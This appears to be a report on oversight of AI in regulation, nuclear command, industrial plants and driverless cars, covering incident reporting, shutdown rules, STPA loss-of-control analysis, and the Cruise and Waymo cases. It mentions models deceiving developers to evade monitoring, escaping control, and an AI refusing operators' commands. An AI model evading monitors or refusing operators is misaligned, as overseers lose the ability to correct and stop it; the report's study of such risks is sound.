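The rules on incident reports also cover loss of control, but with a lower threshold. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, though the law doesn't define the term. If a model escaped its developer's control for a week and injured nobody, this provision would not require a report. A separate provision might, because it covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

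A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Even a 24-hour deadline is far too long for an outside body to stop a fast-moving agent, so the developer must contain the incident itself. The reports are more useful for spotting patterns, such as models from two companies evading the same kind of monitor. Neither database deletion would have qualified as a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion.

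SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside experts to assess risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois' SB 315 addresses audits, loss of control and incident reporting. Audits can find problems that incident reports miss, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and whether its monitors would have detected a model evading control, but would need access to more than the published framework.

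California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of at least 3 per cent. A small fine may still matter if it brings bad publicity, but a developer could decide that reporting late is worth the fine.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Most rules on AI agents depend on how risky a use is and what safeguards surround it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Several governments have said that people must decide whether to use them, however reliable AI becomes.

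On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a limit to military AI when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, UK and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American law and a UN resolution have since addressed the subject.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political |
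| US and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out a president's decision, among other safeguards | Statute, worded as a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation |

None of these is a treaty that bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states. The American statute has the strongest legal status, but it only states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and sets no penalty. A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred federal funding for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

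Outsiders cannot verify governments' commitments to keep humans in control. An inspector can count missile silos, but human control depends on software and procedures that governments keep extremely secret. Even a full inspection would show only how the system worked that day, and a later software update could remove human control.

The commitments are still more credible than this suggests, because they are easy for governments to keep. Leaders have their own strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the decision is so rare that keeping a person in charge of it raises no staffing problem. A public commitment also gives officials and legislators a clear standard to cite if a military programme drifts towards automation.

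The wording leaves room for AI to influence the decision. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president has ten minutes to decide. The president would still make the decision, as the US and China agreed, but might have no independent way to check the warning. The 2022 commitment also covers the actions that inform the decision. A stronger US-China agreement would do the same, and might require that at least one source of warning work without AI.

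### Can a person approve everything?

In ordinary government offices, unlike in nuclear command, agents may take thousands of small actions a day. MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet covering government technology, reported two views on human oversight from a conference in Washington on 21 October. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts and with limited contract support. He preferred to let tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

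The two may disagree less than it seems. Phogat didn't say that a person must approve every tool call, and an official who sets the task and approves the final result could count as in the loop. His agency handles law enforcement data and decisions about people at the border, where a mistake may be hard to reverse. The practical question is which actions a person should approve before the agent takes them.

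Suppose an agency's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best approval screen took about 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing every call would take about 920 hours a day, or more than 150 reviewers working six hours each. If only 0.8 per cent of the calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reviewing those 800 would take just over seven hours in total, which one or two people could do.

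Rojas is therefore right that people can't realistically approve every action, but the calculation doesn't justify removing human approval for the few actions that can't be undone, because a report afterwards would come too late to prevent them.

Reviewing only irreversible actions also requires the agency to identify them beforehand. If its software missed one in ten, 80 irreversible actions a day would go ahead without approval. Reviewers would make mistakes too, as people did in the same experiment even with the best screen. Restricting what agents can do reduces both kinds of error, because an action the agent cannot take needs no review.

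Rojas would not give an agent his own privileges. This is stricter than IMDA's rule of thumb, which only bars people from giving an agent more access than they have. His approach is safer for most tasks, because a senior official may have access to hundreds of systems when the agent needs only two.

Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer at the security company Fortinet Federal, argued at the same event for controls outside the model and for giving the employees responsible for each agent a kill switch. A kill switch avoids the delay of approving every action, but someone still has to be on duty to notice a problem and use the switch. An agency that runs agents overnight without staff would also need an automatic cut-off.

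## AI in power, water and factory control systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories had automatic cut-offs long before AI agents existed. The hardware and software that monitor and control their physical processes are called operational technology. A fault can injure people or leave a town without water, so engineers don't rely on one controller or one operator to catch it.

### The layers of an industrial plant

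A chemical plant might have a vessel that holds gas under pressure. A sensor measures the pressure. A controller, usually a small rugged computer, compares the reading with a target called the setpoint and adjusts the inlet valve. Operators watch the pressure on a screen and can change the setpoint or take control of the valve. Site-wide systems plan production and maintenance, and the company's office network handles orders and accounts.

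A separate safety system has its own sensor, logic and valve. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, this system closes the valve and puts the vessel into a safe state, an action engineers call a trip. No command from the controller can override it. The system therefore works the same way whether the pressure passed the limit because of a programming error, a tired operator or an AI system that chose a bad setpoint.

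This protection works only if the safety system is independent of the controller. If the two share a sensor that sticks at 10 bar, neither will react as the pressure climbs. A network connection can also undermine that independence. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. An AI agent with an engineer's credentials might be able to change the settings of such controllers, so the safety system, like backups, needs credentials that the agent can't obtain.

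A safety system covers only the dangers its designers foresaw and could measure. It will stop a sudden rise in pressure, but it may have no limit that stops an AI system from running a pipe slightly too hot and wearing it out over two years.

### Process safety time

Process safety time is the interval between a fault and the harmful event that follows if the safety system does nothing. It replaces the time to irreversible harm in the timing condition given earlier. Engineers use it to decide how fast the safety system must be, and a common rule of thumb is that the system should respond within half that time.

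Suppose the vessel normally runs at 10 bar and bursts at 16. Its inlet valve jams open and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second, so the process safety time is 12 seconds. The safety system trips at 12 bar and takes 4 seconds to detect the pressure and close its own valve. The example leaves out the mechanical relief valve that a real vessel would have.

| | Normal running | Higher setpoint | Faster inflow |
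|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the start | 10 bar | 11 bar | 10 bar |
| Rise per second after the fault | 0.5 bar | 0.5 bar | 1 bar |
| Process safety time | 12 s | 10 s | 6 s |
| Pressure reaches the trip limit | 4 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Safety valve has closed | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Highest pressure | 14 bar | 14 bar | 16 bar |

If an AI system raises the setpoint to 11 bar to increase output, the pressure in the vessel still peaks at 14 bar because the trip limit hasn't moved. If someone fits a larger inlet pipe to carry out the AI system's production plan, the vessel bursts just as the safety valve closes. Restoring the old margin would mean lowering the trip limit to 10 bar, the normal running pressure, so the plant would need a faster valve instead. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the process safety time whenever AI changes how a plant runs, even if nobody has changed the safety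 system.

A person can still approve setpoint changes, which can wait an hour, but sudden faults like the jammed valve need an automatic response.

### Where AI may advise and where it may act

The most detailed government advice on AI in these plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA published in December 2025 with partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary. It uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant into levels, to describe where companies use or might use AI.

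| Level | Equipment | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Operator screens and control of one process | Warning of early equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Improving workflows, analysing exported plant data |

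Companies typically use predictive models on Levels 0 to 3 and large language models on the office levels. Predictive models learn from sensor data to forecast events such as a pump failure. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. AI systems may also be too slow for a plant's timing requirements, especially if they run in a distant data centre.

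The agencies don't forbid AI from controlling equipment, but they advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If an AI system changes the control logic, they recommend adding points where a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. The guidance doesn't specify how large or how fast a change can be before a person must approve it. Process safety time would be a sensible basis for setting that limit.

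An AI system that only gives advice is safer, but its mistakes can still cause problems. CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 per cent. They list the risk of replacing good equipment too early. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

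Suppose a waterworks has 500 pumps, five of which will fail in the next month. A model catches four of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy pumps, or about 25. It classifies about 95 per cent of all the pumps correctly, but only four of its 29 warnings are real. Engineers who inspect six or seven good pumps for every faulty one may start to ignore the warnings.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back in. A hijacked AI system that can only receive data can produce bad advice but can't open a valve. This protection fails if a supplier has built internet-connected AI into the equipment. The agencies therefore advise plant owners to make suppliers disclose such features, and to settle in the contract when the owner can switch them off.

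### Responsibility, fallback and manual operation

The agencies say people remain ultimately responsible for physical safety, however much of the work AI does. They advise owners to agree in advance what the plant, the AI supplier and any contractor must each do. They also recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell whether the AI or an operator changed a setpoint before an accident.

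Plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI system fails. CISA and its partners recommend setting performance and safety thresholds for switching, and including instructions for bypassing the AI system in emergency procedures. They also want staff to practise checking the AI system's output against sources such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses, partly because operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

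For a fast process, conventional automation is usually a better first fallback than a human operator, because a person can't adjust a valve several times a second. But it must be able to take over from whatever state the AI system leaves the plant in. If the AI system has been running a furnace efficiently at a temperature the old controller never handled, switching back could itself cause an automatic shutdown. One solution is to keep the AI system within the range in which engineers have tested the old controller, though this gives up some of the savings.

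### Google's data centre cooling

Google lets AI set physical equipment directly, within limits of this kind. In 2016 it began using a system from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators checked and applied the settings themselves, which they found too much work. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes the next version, which was already applying its own settings in several data centres.

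Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different cooling settings would affect energy use. It discards options whose effects it can't predict confidently, then picks the most efficient settings that satisfy the operators' safety limits. The data centre's local control system checks these settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

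This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement, but the limits work even when nobody is watching. The five-minute cycle also restricts the AI system to adjustments that can wait, so local equipment must handle sudden changes. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent after nine months, up from 12 per cent at the start. The operators gave up some savings for reliability by keeping the system within a narrower range than it could have used.

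The figures come from the company that built the system, and cooling allows an unusually long time to correct mistakes. A room full of servers takes time to overheat, whereas the vessel in the earlier example would burst in 12 seconds. Google's results therefore support giving AI bounded control of slow processes with a tested fallback, but they are weak evidence that the same arrangement would work in a chemical plant.

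### When stopping is dangerous

Google's operators can switch off the AI system because the cooling continues without it. Switching off the cooling as well would protect nothing and could damage the servers. A shutdown plan for any plant has to treat the AI system and the physical process separately, because the right response to a faulty controller may be to keep the process running.

A nuclear reactor's fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is roughly 200 megawatts. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out power to their cooling systems, and three cores melted. An emergency stop that also cut power to the cooling pumps would create the same danger.

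Stopping less extreme processes can also cause harm. If a waterworks stops its pumps, pressure in the pipes falls and dirty groundwater can leak in. In an aluminium smelter, a power cut of several hours can let the molten metal solidify and ruin the equipment. In some chemical reactors, stopping the stirrer or the coolant lets heat build up until the reaction runs out of control.

The safe state can also change during a job. Before a worker adds the last ingredient to a chemical batch, the safest response to a fault may be to close every valve. Ten minutes later, it may be to keep cooling the batch for another six hours. A single stop button can cover both cases only if it starts a shutdown sequence that depends on the batch's stage.

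Engineers decide beforehand what each piece of equipment should do when it loses its control signal. A ventilation fan might keep running at its last speed, but a pump that did the same while filling a tank could make it overflow. A cooling valve might spring fully open, while a fuel valve springs shut. These responses work without a network connection or a decision by the AI system, but someone has to test them with the whole plant, because two valve positions that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

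### Hazard analysis applied to loss of control

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such combinations before an accident. Engineers developed it for safety-critical industries. They reasoned that accidents happen when people or devices fail to keep a process within safe limits. This can happen even if every part works as designed.

An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then looks for four ways each command could be unsafe. For the vessel's safety valve, the controller might never send the command to close, might send it when the process needs gas, might send it too late, or might end it before the pressure has fallen. Finally, the analyst traces what could cause each unsafe command.

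*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build a general list of ways people could lose control of a system containing AI. In its one detailed case, which is hypothetical, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' conversations and flag planned bombings. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, compare them with information from other sources, and adjust the agent.

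The analysis found several ways this arrangement could fail without any equipment breaking. The controllers might miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. They might add a keyword that unexpectedly changes how the agent treats other conversations. They might also rely on the agent so heavily that they keep using it after noticing mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also cite earlier case studies, including Simon Mylius's analysis of a coding agent that could leak sensitive information through backdoors, which are hidden ways into software.

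Their general list includes two causes that apply directly to industrial plants. People may be too slow to keep up with an AI system and have to act on predictions of what it will do, and those predictions are likely to be poor. Or they may recognise that they should switch it off but refuse because the plant, its owners or its customers depend on it.

An AI system might disobey a command because obeying would be dangerous, for example by refusing to close a valve because the pressure upstream would burst a pipe. Conventional safety devices also block dangerous commands, and engineers generally welcome this. But engineers can read and test the fixed rule in such a device beforehand, whereas an AI system's refusal may be correct, mistaken or the result of a goal that nobody intended. It is safer to put the rule in the conventional device and require the AI system to obey operators' commands.

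In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to study coding agents at a typical AI developer. They identified eight hazards and wrote requirements for preventing and correcting each. Four of the hazards transfer readily to a plant. The examples in the last column are not from their study.

| Hazard | What Carlucci and colleagues require | A possible equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system has more permissions than its task needs | Remove the excess before it can use them | A maintenance model can read pump data but not start pumps |
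| Only automated tools filter the feedback that people see | Give people access to the unfiltered data | A pressure gauge that doesn't pass through the AI system |
| The AI system works faster than oversight can respond | Slow it down or hold its outputs until oversight catches up | A limit on how far a setpoint can move each hour |
| Dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version | Restore that ability before safety-relevant work continues | A tested controller that can take over from the AI system |

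Carlucci and colleagues require the delay in oversight to be shorter than the AI system's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. Engineers could use the requirement in a plant if it compared the delay with process safety time instead. An AI system that makes a thousand harmless adjustments a second may need less supervision than one that makes a single dangerous adjustment a day.

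Operators can come to depend on an AI system without anyone deciding to give up the ability to shut it down. A factory might remove its old controller to save maintenance costs, then let the only engineer who understood it retire. The AI system's off switch would still work, but using it would stop production for months. If dependencies prevent shutdown and cause losses, Carlucci and colleagues recommend stopping the AI system by other means, such as cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials. In a plant, this is safe only if something else can control the equipment.

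A stop command can cause harm if it interrupts a job between its destructive and constructive steps. In software, this could leave a database with the old records deleted and the new ones not yet written. The physical equivalent is a chemical batch stopped after heating but before cooling.

Neither study estimates how likely these failures are. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 detailed scenarios, checked them, and used another instance of the model to group them into roughly 30 types. Relying on a language model in this way may have biased which failures they considered. The lists are useful starting points for engineers who know a particular plant, but a plant that passes every item could still have a hazard that neither study mentions.

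### The EU Machinery Regulation

Some AI systems perform the safety function themselves, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current directive on machine safety. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's compliance guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Products lawfully on the market before then can remain there under the current directive. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, notes that the regulation applies directly in member states, so no country needs to pass its own law first.

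The regulation requires an independent assessment for six categories of equipment, so manufacturers can't certify these products alone. One category listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A model that only chooses a conveyor's speed wouldn't be in this category if a separate conventional device stops the conveyor in an emergency.

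The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, points out that the term might cover only AI that keeps learning after installation, or might also cover AI that stays fixed after training. Most AI in machinery is fixed after training, so the narrow reading would exclude it. The term is ambiguous, though Intertek has a commercial interest in the broad reading, which would create more work for testing companies.

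The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading, because a fixed model doesn't change during use. But the purpose of the rule favours the broad reading, because a fixed camera model can fail to recognise a person in an unfamiliar uniform, and an engineer can't find that weakness by reading its code. Until a court or official guidance settles the question, a manufacturer that gets an independent assessment for a fixed model avoids the risk of having to withdraw the product later.

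A software update can turn an approved model into a different one. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A factory that adds an AI system to an old press may therefore take on duties it didn't have as an ordinary user.

### Montana's abandoned shutdown rule

Montana considered requiring that AI-controlled infrastructure stay under human control, then dropped the requirement. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required organisations using AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a fallback plan for continuing without AI, review the plan every year, and consider what disruption a full shutdown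 might cause.

Daniel Zolnikov, the sponsor of Montana's *Senate Bill No. 212*, requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. In January 2026, the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still listed it under a title about requiring shutdowns, which would mislead anyone who read only the title.

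As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the organisation to write a reasonable risk management policy after it starts using the AI system, but sets no deadline. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The same wording is codified in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). It does not require the organisation to test a fallback or to be able to switch the AI system off.

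The final act also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. It excludes AI intended to perform a narrow procedural task. A company might argue that adjusting a pump's speed is such a task, even though thousands of adjustments together determine a town's water pressure.

A good risk management policy could include everything in the original bill, and the recognised frameworks encourage companies to plan for failures. But a waterworks could write a policy that satisfies the act without checking whether its staff can run the pumps without AI. The original duty would have been easier to inspect, because an official could have asked for the results of the last test.

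The act's main purpose is to protect the right to own and use computers. Government restrictions that infringe on this right must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final act lists only the preparation of a risk management policy. Because the list isn't exhaustive, a county or state agency could still try to impose a shutdown rule. If the rule restricted computer use, the county or agency might have to defend it without the explicit support the original bill offered.

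## Driverless vehicles: permits, safe stops and recalls

Montana let organisations decide whether to keep the ability to switch off the AI that runs their infrastructure. California gives companies less freedom with driverless cars. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its software can drive on public roads, and the DMV can later narrow, suspend or withdraw that permit. The DMV acted against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, and against Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, in November 2026.

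### Permits and operating conditions

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver who can take over, then without a driver, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the current rules, which require cars to complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy trucks 500,000. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. It may need more than the DMV's approval. Waymo also needed permission from the state's utilities commission before it could open in San Diego, according to CBS News.

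Few companies reach the last stage, deploying cars with no human driver. The California Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six that had received permits to test without one, and three that had received permits to deploy driverless cars.

The mileage requirement can screen out poor systems, but it can't show that a car is safe. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, its true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as about one every 17,000 miles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The safety case therefore also needs other evidence, such as simulations and tests on closed tracks.

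A permit also depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, which can include certain districts, types of road, speeds and kinds of weather. The domain works much like a software agent's permissions. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions without cancelling its permit.

The DMV also receives more information than before. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Depending on the permit, companies must also report collisions, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. A single notice can be useful because every car with the same software may have the same fault.

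### The safe stop and remote staff

When a driverless car can't continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the vehicle equivalent of a safe state. This usually means stopping in its lane or at the side of the road. The car has to determine from its sensor data which is safer. A factory's independent safety system can close a valve at a fixed pressure, but the car can't base its choice on any single reading.

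A driverless vehicle can also request help from a person. California distinguishes remote drivers, who control the vehicle, from remote assistants, who advise the software while it continues to drive. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit. The DMV originally proposed the same for assistants, but the final rule requires only a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo's "fleet response" staff respond to queries from its cars. If a car waits for the answer before it moves, a human is in the loop for that manoeuvre.

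### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes what the engineering consultancy Exponent found. The woman had fallen out of view of the car's lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop where it was. The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have achieved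 little even if nobody had been under the car.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after it hit a pedestrian. Once the car started moving again, someone watching with a stop button would probably have been too late. The car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It would cover that distance in under two seconds at that speed, or in about three and a half if it sped up steadily from a standstill.

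Such a rule would have to apply after any collision. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, so a rule that applied only when the car detected that it had hit a person might not have stopped the car. One of the robotaxi's cameras captured part of the woman's legs, so a remote assistant with access to the video might have noticed her.

Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. But according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise briefed regulators and city officials later that day. It says it played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but its staff didn't point the dragging out. Fortune (2024) reported that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting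 the woman.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to deceive. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

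About three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. This sent the company back to the first stage, testing with a safety driver. The utilities commission began separate proceedings, which Cruise offered to settle in January 2024.

The permit system worked in that driverless Cruise cars left California's roads. But the DMV needs to know what happened to have good grounds for withdrawing a permit, and in this case much of its information came from Cruise itself. A requirement to hand over the complete video and vehicle logs within a day would have made the DMV less dependent on what Cruise's staff chose to mention.

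### The San Francisco power cut

In the Cruise collision, the car should have stayed where it was. Two years later, cars that stayed where they were caused the problem.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed. Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service.

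Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation before proceeding. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, which added to the congestion.

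Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request. They can answer 40 a minute, which is ample if the fleet normally sends ten a minute. If 600 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Doubling the staff would only cut that wait to seven and a half minutes, and the extra 20 people would have little to do on most other days.

The order in which assistants answer the cars' requests also matters. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to move while another Waymo is still blocking it. They would need to treat the stopped cars as one traffic jam and free the front car first.

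It is sensible for a driverless car to stop and request help if it cannot determine how to proceed on a quiet street. When hundreds of cars stop in the same district, they can obstruct fire engines and ambulances, so a safe state for one vehicle may be unsafe for a fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

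Koopman's proposal for remote confirmation after a crash is still reasonable, because crashes usually involve one car at a time. A power cut affects every car in the area, so cars need to be able to cross the junction or get out of the way without remote confirmation. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo would change its software to improve how the whole fleet handles power cuts.

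California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, so that a firefighter can move a stranded car. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. A power cut or earthquake may break the connection needed to send that order, and a car stuck in a traffic jam can't leave even if the order arrives.

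State senator Dave Cortese introduced Senate Bill 1246, which would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A limit could shorten ordinary delays, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a backlog in a citywide emergency, because a company with enough operators to help a few cars at a time may have far too few when all its cars need help.

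### Software recalls

When a driverless car has a safety defect, its maker can often correct the whole fleet without bringing any cars into a garage. The correction is still legally a recall, and the company files a report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so it doesn't have to find owners and persuade them to accept the repair.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the chronology of one such recall. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, as in the Cruise collision, a response meant to reduce one danger could create another.

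Waymo's safety committee met the day after the Bay Area incidents and restricted freeway driving. The company decided on 8 June to issue a recall and updated all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

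The update clearly didn't solve the problem. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that Waymo's later filings describe eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with the 13 construction-zone entries in 38 days before the recall. The counts cover slightly different kinds of incident, and Waymo had expanded its service in August, so the rate per mile may have fallen.

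On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Both covered its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in May, in which a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal but started moving again when something briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had finished the hand-signal fix before filing the recall but was still working on the freeway fix.

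The same report covered a new NHTSA inquiry into an older recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) described Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened afterwards. Another recall, over cars that drove into standing water, affected more than 3,000 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

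| Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Nearly 3,000 in the new inquiry | Software update in late 2025, which may have failed |
| Driving into standing water | More than 3,000 | Tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026, as an interim measure |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update in June 2026, but similar incidents followed |
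| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway trips while Waymo works on a fix |
| Moving despite an officer's stop signal | 4,488 | Software update completed on 6 November 2026 |

Waymo had no finished software fix for standing water and closed lanes, so it narrowed its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. A restriction like this is easier to verify than a software fix. Anyone can check whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway, but Waymo has to test new software in many different construction zones to find out whether it recognises them. A fleet-wide update can also introduce a new fault into every car at once, whereas a ban on freeway trips mostly makes journeys slower.

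### Why California could withdraw permission

The DMV imposed its own freeway ban before Waymo filed the November recalls. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

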